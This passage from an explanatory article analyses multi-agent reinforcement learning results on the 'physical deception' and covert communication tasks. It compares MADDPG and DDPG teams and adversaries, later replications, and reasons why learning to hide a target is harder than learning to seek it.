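- μₖ is agent k's actor, o′ₖ is what agent k observes after the step, and a′ₖ is the action it would take next.
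- Q′ᵢ and μ′ₖ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the actors.

The copies are known as target networks, a name that has nothing to do with the target landmark. They are needed because yᵢ depends on the critic's own estimates. If those estimates fed straight back into yᵢ, an error could reinforce itself. After each update, every weight θ′ in a copy therefore moves only 1% of the way towards the corresponding current weight θ:

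θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.01.

At this rate, a copy takes about 69 updates to close half of any gap.

The actor then changes its weights θᵢ in the direction that raises its expected return J:

∇J(θᵢ) = E[∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂, a₃)], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

The second gradient, taken with respect to aᵢ, gives the small change in agent i's action that would raise the critic's estimate fastest. The first gives the adjustment to the actor's weights that would produce that change. The program recalculates agent i's action with its current actor but keeps the other two agents' actions from the stored step.

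### Why the environment becomes stationary

Lowe and colleagues' main argument for central critics is that, for any two sets of policies π and π′,

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃, π) = P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃, π′).

Once all the actions are known, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on the policies that chose them. If the adversary moved left in a stored step, that step remains a correct record of what happens when it moves left, even if the adversary would now move right. MADDPG also uses recent copies of the actors to compute the actions that follow the stored step, so yᵢ reflects the adversary's recent policy.

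The argument covers how the agents move, but not the value of a position. That value depends on how everyone will play for the rest of the episode, so the critics have to keep relearning it. The argument also assumes that the critic receives the full state. In physical deception the observations leave out velocities, so the same observations and actions can lead to different positions. Lowe and colleagues allow x to include extra state information, which would solve this problem.

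A more practical limitation is that the team's critics need the adversary's policy to calculate a′₃, and a real opponent would not share its policy. Lowe and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the other agent's recorded actions, and using those predictions instead. They tested this in a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. The models were imperfect, but the agents succeeded as often as with the true policies. But the task was fully cooperative, and the method still needed a record of what the other agent observed and did.

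### One update in physical deception

The numbers in this example are invented, but MADDPG performs the same calculation. The target is at 0 and the decoy at 1. Agent 1 is on the target, agent 2 is close to it, and the adversary is halfway between the landmarks. At this stage of training, the adversary moves towards a landmark when both team agents gather there and stays in the middle when they separate. Suppose that one step by agent 2 towards the decoy is enough to keep the adversary in the middle.

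| Agent 2's action | Team reward now | Team reward over the next five steps | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the decoy | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Stays near the target | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.40 |

Agent 2's step doesn't change the immediate reward, because agent 1 is still the nearest to the target and the adversary hasn't reacted yet. The benefit comes entirely from what the adversary does next.

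When the program draws this step from the buffer, it gives the adversary's new observation to the copy of the adversary's actor, whose output is to stay in the middle. Agent 2's critic then values the new situation at 2.26. If agent 2 had stayed near the target, the adversary would have moved in and the value would have been 0.95. Discounting these values and adding the reward of 0.5 gives 2.65 for the decoy move and 1.40 for staying, and the critic's estimates move towards these numbers. The actor's gradient now favours the decoy, even though that move brought no extra immediate reward.

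Under DDPG, the corresponding value is

y₂ = r₂ + γ·Q′₂(o′₂, μ′₂(o′₂)),

which contains no action by the adversary. Agent 2 can still learn that splitting up is valuable, since it observes everyone's position. But it has to learn this from stored steps in which adversaries of different ages reacted differently. If half of the relevant samples date from a time when the adversary ignored agent 2, the apparent advantage of the step falls from 1.25 to about 0.62. Noise from the teammate's changing behaviour can hide what is left.

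### What the trained teams did

In the two patterns that Lowe and colleagues illustrated, the team trained with MADDPG covered both landmarks. When the team was trained with DDPG, one agent ran to the target and led the adversary there, while the other agent went elsewhere.

The DDPG result is consistent with how the reward is structured. An agent that approaches the target raises the team's reward immediately, so it can learn to do so without predicting what others will do. The second agent helps only by affecting the adversary, and that effect is harder to detect when each agent learns separately. With two landmarks, DDPG teams still reached the target in about seven out of ten episodes, so they failed mainly at hiding it. However, the pictures are only examples, and the paper's success rates measure how often a team reached the target, not how often it covered both landmarks.

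Lowe and colleagues ran the training 10 times, each with a different seed for the random numbers. The program updated the two-layer, 64-unit networks after every 100 new steps, or four 25-step episodes, with a learning rate of 0.01. The paper gives the batch size as 1,024 episodes, although its pseudocode samples individual steps. After training, the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 further trials.

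The paper reports training the agents "until convergence" and doesn't give a number of episodes for this game. OpenAI's released code, whose instructions Ecosyste.ms reproduces, runs for 60,000 episodes by default, which is 1.5 million steps and about 15,000 rounds of updates. Users can choose MADDPG or DDPG separately for the team and the adversary. According to the instructions, OpenAI has restructured the code, and results may differ from the paper's.

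### How much did the central critic help?

Lowe and colleagues also argued that a central critic makes the actor's gradient less noisy, because it removes uncertainty about what the other agents did. Later theory contradicts this, at least for cooperative teams. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that once the critics have converged, central and local critics give the same gradient on average, and the central critic's gradient is at least as noisy as the local critic's.

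Their breakfast example shows why a central critic can make an agent's updates less steady. One agent chooses cereal or pickles, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A central critic values it at 3 when the other agent picks milk and at 0 when it picks vodka. These values also average 1.5, but the first agent's updates now vary with its teammate's choices. The central critic's estimates are easier to learn, though, so the choice is a trade-off between more accurate values and steadier policies.

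A central critic also doesn't guarantee coordination. In Lyu and colleagues' Cleaner task, two agents explore a maze with two paths and do best if they split up. In teams with central critics, both agents ended up taking the longer path. In most of the other tasks, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports no clear winner across tasks, and adds that critics based on the simulator's state alone can give biased gradients.

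These results don't overturn the 2017 comparison, because the proofs assume a cooperative team whose critics have already converged under fixed policies. MADDPG learns from old experience while an adversary keeps changing, and knowing everyone's actions should help most in that setting. But the proofs do weaken the claim that central critics work by reducing noise in the actor's gradient. Stationary dynamics and up-to-date reactions better explain the split-up teams, although Lowe and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

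### Algorithms in recent use

Researchers still use the 2017 method as a reference point. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, studied a learner that must infer its opponent's reward from their interactions. They tested it on the usual three-agent form of physical deception and cite Lowe and colleagues for the baseline, in which both sides know their own rewards. The baseline team averaged 5.03 per episode, and the team trained with inferred rewards averaged 4.84.

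Mao and colleagues describe the baseline as the best achievable performance, but two of their weaker comparison methods gave the team higher scores (7.59 and 13.09). A team's score depends on how well its adversary plays, so a high score alone doesn't show that the team is good at hiding. Mao and colleagues also treated the two team agents as a single learner, which avoids much of the coordination problem that MADDPG was designed to solve.

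Aydeniz and colleagues trained their three-agent teams with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and the adversary with ordinary PPO. MAPPO keeps the central critic but collects 1,200 new steps for each round of updates instead of reusing a large store of old ones, so stale experience is much less of a problem. Unlike the 2017 actors, theirs also have memory, so the adversary can use the team's earlier movements.

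## Which side is harder to train?

The team is harder to train, judging by the experiments that scored both sides. Lowe and colleagues tried every pairing of MADDPG and DDPG for the team and the adversary. With two landmarks, the choice of algorithm for the team affected the result nearly twice as much as the choice for the adversary. A later replication found an even larger difference. The two experiments gave different results on what a badly trained team gets wrong, and neither measured concealment directly.

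### The 2017 results

A side succeeded in an episode if it came within a small distance of the target. The table gives success rates in per cent. The gap is the team's rate minus the adversary's, in percentage points.

| Landmarks | Team | Adversary | Team success | Adversary success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4 | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| 2 | MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2 | 16.4 | 75.8 |
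| 2 | DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9 | 59.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | DDPG | DDPG | 74.7 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| 4 | MADDPG | MADDPG | 81.5 | 28.3 | 53.2 |
| 4 | MADDPG | DDPG | 69.6 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| 4 | DDPG | MADDPG | 35.7 | 32.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | DDPG | DDPG | 18.4 | 35.8 | −17.4 |

The 49.4 is probably a slip, since the two rates beside it differ by 49.8.

With two landmarks and a MADDPG adversary, changing the team from MADDPG to DDPG cuts the gap between the team's and the adversary's success rates from 55.2 points to 9.9. The team reaches the target less often (down 25.5 points) and hides it less well, so the adversary reaches it more often (up 19.8). Changing only the adversary to DDPG raises the gap from 55.2 to 75.8, almost entirely because the adversary succeeds less often. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, changing the team's algorithm changes the gap by about 42 points, and changing the adversary's changes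 it by about 23.

With four landmarks, the team's algorithm matters even more, at about 58 points. Giving the adversary the weaker algorithm shrinks the gap, mainly because the team reaches the target less often. A MADDPG team's success falls from 81.5% to 69.6%, and a DDPG team's from 35.7% to 18.4%. This is odd because a weaker adversary should help the team. The adversary can't block anyone in this game, so weakening it gives the team no obvious reason to miss the target. Chance differences between training runs may explain the result, but the paper reports averages from ten runs without saying how much the runs varied.

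The worst result is the DDPG team's loss to a DDPG adversary, by 17.4 points. The team's 18.4% success rate is a larger problem than the adversary's 35.8%, which is only moderately better than the 25% it would get by picking one of the four landmarks at random. Four agents sent to four different landmarks would have reached the target every time, and each of these agents could observe exactly where the target was. Lowe and colleagues, however, describe these teams as failing to deceive even other DDPG agents.

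### A replication with a different failure

Google (2018) published a notebook that repeats the two-landmark experiment. Each run trained one pairing of algorithms for 60,000 episodes, so every adversary had a long time to adapt to the team it faced. The notebook then measured distances in the last frame of about 1,000 episodes per run. The adversary succeeded if it was within 0.4 units of the target, and the team succeeded if at least one of its agents was.

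| Team | Adversary | Team success | Adversary success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.7 | 34.0 | 60.7 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 94.8 | 31.9 | 62.9 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 44.6 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 52.5 | 35.6 | 16.9 |

Google picked the 0.4 threshold because it gave results resembling the 2017 table, so the overall level of the rates is weak evidence of agreement. However, no single threshold could have produced the whole pattern.

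The team's algorithm again matters far more than the adversary's. Weakening the team's algorithm lowers the gap by 50 points against a MADDPG adversary and 46 against a DDPG one, while changing the adversary's algorithm moves the gap by 2 or 6 points.

In the 2017 experiment, the MADDPG adversary's success rate rose from 39.2% against a MADDPG team to 59.0% against a weaker DDPG team. In the replication, it was 34.0% against both, and the DDPG team did worse only because it reached the target less often. For comparison, two agents that never moved from their random starting points would be within 0.4 of the target in about 20% of episodes.

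According to the notebook, DDPG did worse in some experiments than in the original paper, and its rewards seemed to vary more from run to run. Each pairing had about five runs, so one or two in which the team learned almost nothing could lower the average a lot. A rate of 52.5% therefore doesn't mean that a typical DDPG team reached the target half the time.

The row for the DDPG team against the MADDPG adversary also appears to contain a mistake. The code pools five result files for this row. Four have names containing "dm", the notebook's label for that pairing, but the fifth is "md4", which belongs to the reverse pairing. This looks like a typo, because the notebook's plots for the same pairing use "dm4".

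If the stray run was typical of its own pairing and all five runs were the same size, removing it would lower the team's success rate from 44.6% to about 32%, slightly below the adversary's, which would stay near 35%. Correcting the mistake would strengthen the case that the team is harder to train, but it would also move the replication's result further from the 68.9% that Lowe and colleagues reported for the same pairing.

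### What a success rate measures

Lowe and colleagues write that MADDPG teams deceived the adversary by "covering all of the landmarks around 94% of the time". But their table defines that figure as how often the team came close to the target, so two agents that both ran straight there would score 100%. The replication supports the table's definition, because its code uses the nearest agent's distance from the target and gives 94.7%.

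The adversary's success rate is harder to interpret. An adversary that picks a landmark at random should succeed about 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. But the squared penalty in OpenAI's code favours hovering between landmarks when the target is unclear, and whether that counts as success depends on how far apart the landmarks are and how strict the threshold is.

The next table gives the success rates of several imaginary adversaries, calculated for two landmarks placed at random in the game's 2-by-2 square. OpenAI's code uses the 0.16 threshold in an optional all-or-nothing version of the reward. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent can succeed without touching the target, because the radii of the two discs, 0.15 and 0.08, add up to only 0.23.

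| Adversary | Threshold 0.16 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, waits at the midpoint | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| No information, picks a landmark at random | 51% | 52% | 55% |
| No information, picks whichever position gives the best chance of success | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Belief of 0.7 in one landmark, stands at the weighted average | 13% | 28% | 55% |
| Belief of 0.7 in one landmark, goes to it | 71% | 71% | 73% |

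The last two rows assume the belief is accurate, so the favoured landmark is the target 70% of the time. At a threshold of 0.4, an adversary that has learned this much and hedges scores the same as one that guesses blindly, so we can't tell them apart by success rate alone.

The replication's adversaries succeeded between 32% and 36% of the time, close to the 34% that an adversary would get by waiting at the midpoint and ignoring the team. If they had held an accurate belief of 0.7 and hedged as the squared penalty favours, they would have succeeded about 55% of the time. The simplest explanation is that they learned to wait near the midpoint and found out almost nothing about the target from watching either kind of team. That would mean they were uncertain about the target but not misled, though other behaviour could produce the same success rate.

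The 2017 rates are more ambiguous because the paper describes its threshold only as a small distance. Against a MADDPG team, the DDPG adversary succeeded 16.4% of the time. If the threshold was near 0.25, hovering would produce that rate. If it was 0.4, the adversary did worse than one that ignored the team and waited in the middle would have, perhaps because the team lured it away or because it had learned poorly. The MADDPG adversary's 59.0% success against DDPG teams is also less decisive, since at 0.4 an adversary without any information could in principle reach 67%. However, training didn't reward the adversary for success under a threshold, so it had no incentive to learn a strategy that would reach that rate.

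A trained adversary may also have learned a stranger strategy than following or hovering. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximated trained policies in this game with short logical rules. In its example, the adversary moves towards a landmark if no team agent lies in the same direction, and it avoids agents that are in its way. An adversary that behaves like this tends to go elsewhere when a team agent stands on the target. The rules only approximate one policy, but they show why it would be risky to attribute every adversary's failure to good hiding.

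The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the adversary. A team's success can range from 0% to 100% depending on how well it plays, but even the best adversary can't do much better than chance against a team that hides perfectly, so a better algorithm can't help it much. Teams that leak information provide a better test. In the 2017 results, switching the adversary from DDPG to MADDPG raised its success against DDPG teams from 38.6% to 59.0%. Switching the team's algorithm also changes two of the three learners, while switching the adversary's changes only one.

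### Hiding a message instead of a landmark

Covert communication is the other 2017 task that requires secrecy. An agent called Alice sends one of two possible messages to Bob over a channel that an adversary, Eve, can also read. Alice and Bob share a random key that takes one of two values, and none of the agents move. The team's reward rises when Bob reconstructs the message accurately and falls when Eve does.

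This task has a simple perfect solution. Alice sends one signal if the message and the key match and another if they differ. Bob knows the key, so he can recover the message. Eve sees each signal equally often for both messages, so she can only guess. Bob therefore succeeds 100% of the time and Eve 50%, and this gap of 50 points is the best the team can guarantee.

| Alice and Bob | Eve | Bob's success | Eve's success | Gap |
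|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 96.5 | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 65.3 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 96.8 | 44.4 | 52.4 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 92.7 | 67.6 | 25.1 |

MADDPG teams came close to the perfect solution, whichever algorithm Eve used. The gap of 52.4 exceeds 50 only because the DDPG Eve did a little worse than guessing.

The DDPG teams failed in two ways. Against a DDPG Eve, Bob understood 92.7% of the messages, but Eve reconstructed 67.6%, so the team learned to communicate without learning to keep its messages secret. Against a MADDPG Eve, Bob did only 1 point better than Eve. His only advantage over her is the key, so the team seems to have hardly learned to use it.

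The asymmetry is similar to the one in physical deception. On average, changing the team's algorithm changes the result by about 35 points, while changing Eve's changes it by about 16. Finding a similar asymmetry in a second game, with no landmarks, no hovering and a known best solution, makes it less likely that the original result came from a quirk of movement or distance. But both results come from the same paper and the same two algorithms, again with ten training runs.

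Later work suggests that the covert communication results are more sensitive to how the agents are trained. *maddpg rllib*, a re-implementation of MADDPG, performed similarly to OpenAI's version on every task tested except covert communication. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) compared MADDPG with a successor, MATD3, which gives each agent two central critics to reduce inflated value estimates. Over 20 trials of each pairing, MATD3 did better in physical deception and MADDPG did better in covert communication. According to the paper, this is because physical deception rewards a stable strategy, while covert communication rewards quick adaptation to the adversary. The two tasks may therefore be hard for different reasons, even though the team has a secret in both.

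### Later results that measure covering

In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the team covered the landmarks, which the 2017 text only described. The team succeeded if its two agents covered both landmarks at the same time for at least one step of the episode. With MADDPG on both sides, it succeeded in 90% of episodes. Lowe and colleagues' claim about covering was therefore about right for a well-trained team, although their 94% measured something else.

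The adversary in this test succeeded 62% of the time, but it only had to come close to the target at some point in the episode. An adversary with enough time to visit both landmarks would score 100% without inferring anything. Milani and colleagues take success above about 50% as a sign that the adversary uses information about the team, but such a score doesn't establish that under this scoring rule.

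Their main experiment compares the two sides by replacing the trained neural networks with small decision trees, which choose an action by applying a few yes-or-no tests to an agent's observation. If a short tree can reproduce a policy, the policy is in some sense simple. The table shows how each side performed against a MADDPG opponent when its policy was a tree with at most four tests on any path.

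| Policy | Team covers both landmarks | Adversary reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original MADDPG network | 90% | 62% |
| Teammates' trees built together (MAVIPER) | 76% | 40% |
| Each tree built separately (IVIPER) | 32% | 43% |
| Trees that copy recorded actions | 26% | 46% |
| Trees built with an older method, fitted Q-iteration | 0% | 8% |

For the team, building the trees together raised success from 32% to 76%. For the adversary, the first three tree methods gave similar results, and Milani and colleagues suggest that its strategy may be simple enough for a less sophisticated method to capture. This explanation is only partly convincing, because all three methods lost about a quarter or more of the original adversary's success. As Milani and colleagues also suggest, they may have captured the easy part of its behaviour, such as going to a landmark, and missed whatever helped it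 choose the right one.

The trees may also explain why the 2017 experiment and the replication disagreed. The MADDPG adversary reached the target 77% of the time against the teams whose trees were built separately or copied from recorded actions, compared with 62% against the original team. In the separately built teams, both agents relied mainly on the target's position, which would make the target easier to identify. The adversary reached the target only 58% of the time against the fitted Q-iteration team, which never covered both landmarks.

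A team can therefore fail by sending both agents to the target, which reveals it, or by wandering, which reveals little but doesn't reach the target. The 2017 DDPG teams reached the target in about 70% of two-landmark episodes, often enough for the adversary to learn from them. The replication's teams reached it much less often, so the adversary had less to follow. This explanation also fits the four-landmark results, where DDPG teams rarely reached the target and adversaries did only a little better than chance. Nobody has tested it by examining the individual runs.

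Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, also report both sides' success rates. They trained a DDPG team with extra objectives that encourage exploration and make one agent help its teammate learn. Against a MADDPG adversary, the team reached the target 95.2% of the time, matching a MADDPG team, but the adversary reached it 45.1% of the time, compared with the 39.2% reported in 2017. The other four rows of their table are identical to those in the 2017 paper, so they are not a second replication.

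Team rewards can't replace separate success rates because they also depend on how well the adversary plays. When Milani and colleagues replaced one team agent with a decision tree that made up to six checks before choosing an action, the trees trained to copy recorded actions earned the highest team reward, but the trees trained with MAVIPER covered both landmarks more reliably.

*DiffFP* (2025) scores a version of the game with wins and draws. The team wins if an agent reaches the target without being caught, and the adversary wins only if it intercepts that agent. Catching the decoy counts as a failure, and a hovering adversary no longer gets credit for happening to be near the target. The experiment also suggests that an adversary that looks easy to train may have stopped improving early, with a lot left to learn. Population-based training, which added two more adversaries, improved the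 adversary's performance against DiffFP's team by 90% over an earlier training method.

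## Why is hiding harder to learn than seeking?

Hiding may be harder to learn because it is rewarded under narrower conditions than seeking. The adversary's reward rises whenever it moves closer to the target. A team agent that covers a decoy gains only if the adversary reacts to it, and only while a teammate is near the target. This difference follows from the reward formulas, and experiments in related games suggest that it slows learning. Other explanations, such as the need for random play, have weaker evidence, and some results suggest that seeking can be just as hard.

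### A decoy pays off only through the adversary

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) writes the rewards of the maintained game compactly:

r_adv = −‖target − p_adv‖

r_team = −minⱼ ‖target − pⱼ‖ − r_adv

Here p is a position, and the minimum selects the team agent nearest the target. While agent 1 is nearest, agent 2 can affect the team's reward only by changing where the adversary goes.

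The chain rule shows how much longer this route is. For the adversary, the effect of an action a_adv on its reward has two factors:

(∂r_adv/∂p_adv) · (∂p_adv/∂a_adv).

For agent 2, the effect of an action on the team's reward one step later has four:

(∂r_team/∂p_adv) · (∂p_adv/∂a_adv) · (∂a_adv/∂p₂) · (∂p₂/∂a₂).

The main difficulty is ∂a_adv/∂p₂, which measures how much the adversary's action changes when agent 2 moves. It depends on the adversary's network and keeps changing during training. If the adversary ignores agent 2, this term is zero, and so is the whole product. The delay itself matters little, since one step of discounting is only a 5% reduction.

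The formulas show that the reward is indirect, but not that this makes learning hard. The closest test is in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (Ghiya and Sycara, 2020). Teammates could exchange messages, and their reward had two parts: a coverage reward for having one agent on each landmark, and a deception reward that depended only on how far the adversary was from the target. Teams learned to cover the landmarks reliably from the coverage reward, but in preliminary runs with the deception reward alone, they never settled on any sensible behaviour.

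So these networks could learn to cover landmarks when they were rewarded directly for it. But the paper gives no figures for the preliminary runs, and the deception reward is harsher than the 2017 reward because it gives the team nothing for reaching the target.

Training failed again when deception made up half of the reward, even though the adversary followed a fixed script, so a changing opponent can't have been the cause. The script sent the adversary to whichever landmark a team agent was standing closest to. The agent at the target could fool the adversary by standing slightly off the landmark, but this reduced the coverage reward, so the failure may have come from a conflict between the deception and coverage rewards.

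*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) tested a direct reward for deception in a six-player game. Four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others are on. In four training runs, the agents received only the game's rewards. In four more, red also received a bonus for actions that should lower the other players' belief that it was red.

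Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. Blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. A blue player that ignored everything it saw would have averaged 0.659. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (±0.08 and ±0.07) and overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Red's score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus, where −10 is a loss and 10 is a win.

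Aitchison and colleagues do not establish whether red failed to deceive on its own because deception was hard to learn or because it was worth little. Difficulty seems to have been at least part of the reason, because red was already training to maximise its score and still missed a strategy worth 1.5 points more. The green player, however, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus, so an indirect reward is sometimes enough for an agent to learn deception.

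### Two agents have to change together

Whether an agent should cover the decoy also depends on its teammate. The next table compares two adversaries in the one-move game with landmarks 1 unit apart. One always waits at the midpoint. The other goes to the team agents if they are together and waits at the midpoint if they split up.

| Teammate's position | Agent's choice | Team reward, adversary always waits | Team reward, adversary follows |
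|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 0.5 | 0 |
| Target | Decoy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decoy | Target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decoy | Decoy | −0.5 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the teammate goes to the target. Against the adversary that follows, going to the decoy earns 0.5q on average and going to the target earns 0.5(1 − q), so the decoy is better only if q is above one half. Early in training, when neither agent reaches the target reliably, each agent's best move is to go there itself.

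The agents also need a way to divide the landmarks among themselves that doesn't depend on which one is the target. If N agents each pick one of N landmarks at random, they cover every landmark with probability N!/Nᴺ. That is 50% for two agents, 22% for three and 9% for four.

All of this is inferred from the rewards, but Fayad and Ibrahim provide some experimental support. Their extra objectives for exploration and for helping a teammate widened the gap between the team's and the adversary's success rates to 50.1 points, from 9.9 for plain DDPG. In a separate StarCraft test, removing the exploration rewards did little harm, while removing the term for helping teammates did a lot. This suggests that the agents struggled mainly to learn how their actions affected each other, rather than to try enough combinations of actions.

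They also proved that trying every combination gets much harder as the team grows. If n agents each choose among L actions at random, there are M = Lⁿ joint actions, and the expected number of steps needed to try them all is

M · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M),

which is more than n·Lⁿ·ln L. With the five actions of physical deception, two agents need about 95 steps and four need about 4,400. Nine agents would need about 29 million, almost 20 times the length of OpenAI's default training run. Agents don't have to try every combination to learn a good policy, but the calculation shows how little of the joint space a large team can explore by chance.

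### The chance of a useful gradient step

Lowe and colleagues proved a related result about gradients, which is the source of the earlier example in which N agents choose 0 or 1. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, which starts at 0.5, and the reward R is 1 if every agent chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. The proof that a single trial improves the policies with probability 0.5ᴺ has four steps:

1. The expected reward is J = θ₁θ₂…θ_N. Its derivative with respect to any θᵢ is the product of the others, which is 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ at the start. Every agent should therefore choose 1 more often.
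2. The policy-gradient method estimates that derivative from one trial as ĝᵢ = R · [aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)], where aᵢ is the agent's choice. At θᵢ = 0.5, this equals R · (4aᵢ − 2).
3. If any agent chooses 0, then R = 0, every estimate is 0 and no policy changes. If all choose 1, every estimate is 2, and the inner product of the estimated and true gradients is 2N · 0.5ᴺ⁻¹, which is positive.
4. The agents choose independently, so they all choose 1 with probability 0.5ᴺ.

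The paper gives the estimate in the second step as R · (2aᵢ − 1), which is half the correct value but points in the same direction. More seriously, the proposition as stated rewards the agents when they all choose 0 or all choose 1. The expected reward is then θ₁…θ_N + (1 − θ₁)…(1 − θ_N), whose derivative at the starting point is 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ = 0. No direction is correct, so the probability of a correct step would be zero. Partway through, the published proof switches to a reward only for all choosing 1.

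Most trials in this example are uninformative rather than misleading. With N agents, the estimate's mean is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1) times its standard deviation, so averaging 2ᴺ − 1 trials makes the two equal. That takes 3 trials for two agents, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten.

The proposition can't explain why DDPG teams of two did badly, since three trials is very few. It also concerns a different kind of gradient estimate from DDPG's, which relies on a critic, and physical deception gives a reward at every step. The proposition does show that chance coordination becomes exponentially rarer as a team grows, which is consistent with the much worse results of DDPG teams with four landmarks.

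### Running straight to the target

Going to the target is easy to learn because it raises the reward immediately. Against an adversary that always waits in the middle, it is also never worse than going to the decoy. If both agents learn to go to the target and the adversary learns to follow them, the team's reward falls to 0, although either agent could raise it to 0.5 by going to the decoy.

Hiding is harder to learn because an agent may have to travel a long way before its reward improves. Suppose the adversary heads for the landmark closest to the team's average position. Agent 2 can then move most of the way to the decoy while agent 1 stays on the target, and the adversary still goes to the target. Small random changes in agent 2's actions don't improve the reward, so training doesn't reinforce them. An adversary that hedges according to its belief about the target would react to smaller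 moves, which should make the decoy role easier to discover.

Some evidence suggests that teams get stuck this way. In the DDPG team that Lowe and colleagues illustrated, one agent ran to the target with the adversary behind it, and the decision trees that Milani and colleagues built separately for each agent relied mainly on the target's position. But the DDPG teams in Google's replication often missed the target, so training must also fail in other ways.

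### An adversary that doesn't react

Hiding brings no benefit if the adversary hasn't learned to use the team's positions. Against the adversary that always waits in the middle, the team gets 0.5 whether its agents split up or both go to the target. The team therefore has no reason to conceal the target until the adversary is fairly good at inferring it.

The same problem can return after the team has learned to hide. The team's positions no longer reveal the target, so the adversary has no reason to keep tracking them. Once it stops, the team loses nothing by drifting back to the target, until the adversary learns to follow it again. Lowe and colleagues observed large swings in reward in covert communication as the two sides adapted to each other, and DDPG often failed to overcome them. They did not report such a cycle in physical deception, so there it is only a prediction based on how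 the agents are rewarded.

Ghiya and Sycara's experiment shows more clearly that what the team learns depends on its adversary. Their agent at the target learned to stand a little away from it, which works against an adversary that follows the closest agent. An adversary that had learned this habit could use it to identify the target.

This dependence comes from the reward, not from hiding itself. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trained an agent to hide its goal without an opponent. They penalised the agent for behaviour that revealed the goal.

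### Changing opponents and random play

Even when the adversary reacts, its reactions change. A team that feints towards the decoy beats an adversary that follows it. The adversary can then learn to go to the other landmark. Once it does, the team does better by going straight to the target, and following works again. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) explains that when agents simply train against each other, policy-gradient methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling on an equilibrium.

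The usual solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among its moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses the same move loses every round to an opponent that knows this, but no opponent can exploit a player that chooses each move at random with equal probability. MADDPG and DDPG, as Lowe and colleagues describe them, learn deterministic policies, so they can't represent a mixed strategy once the exploration noise is removed.

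In the standard version of physical deception, the team has as many agents as landmarks, so it can hide its goal by covering all the landmarks in the same way, whichever one is the target.

Agents need to choose randomly when there are too few of them to cover every landmark. Suppose two agents must hide which of three landmarks, A, B and C, is their target, and each landmark is 1 unit from the others. If they cover the target and a randomly chosen decoy, the adversary can't tell which of the two is the target, and the team scores 0.5. With a fixed rule, the agents could cover A and B when either is the target, but they would then have to cover C and another landmark when C is the target, which reveals it. That rule scores 0.5 for two targets and 0 for the third, an average of 1/3, and no fixed rule can do better. The agents could use the random starting positions instead of a coin toss,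 but only against an adversary that doesn't remember them.

*DiffFP* offers some evidence from a hidden-target game. All of its methods used fictitious play, in which each side trains against a mixture of its opponent's past policies instead of only the latest one. Against the same adversary, a team trained with the deterministic method TD3 won 50 games out of 100. Teams trained with SAC and QSM, which both randomise their actions, won 62 and 63. A difference of 12 or 13 games in 100 could easily be chance. The result also doesn't show that being able to mix different plans helped. SAC tends to concentrate on one kind of behaviour and QSM can represent several, but they did about equally well.

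Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary methods can work in games with hidden information if researchers tune them well. They did 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. They measured exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to the best possible opponent. PPO and two other generic policy-gradient methods did at least as well as algorithms designed for such games.

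Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies gave PPO too small an incentive to keep its actions random. A larger incentive may not suit every hiding problem. In Hexner's game, PPO did badly, and Ghimire and colleagues suspected that it kept too much probability on actions that the best strategy never uses. None of the five benchmark games has teams, and four of them are fairly similar. Results on these games show that a changing opponent and the need for random play can be overcome, but not how much these problems contributed to the team's difficulty in 2017.

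### Evidence that seeking is hard too

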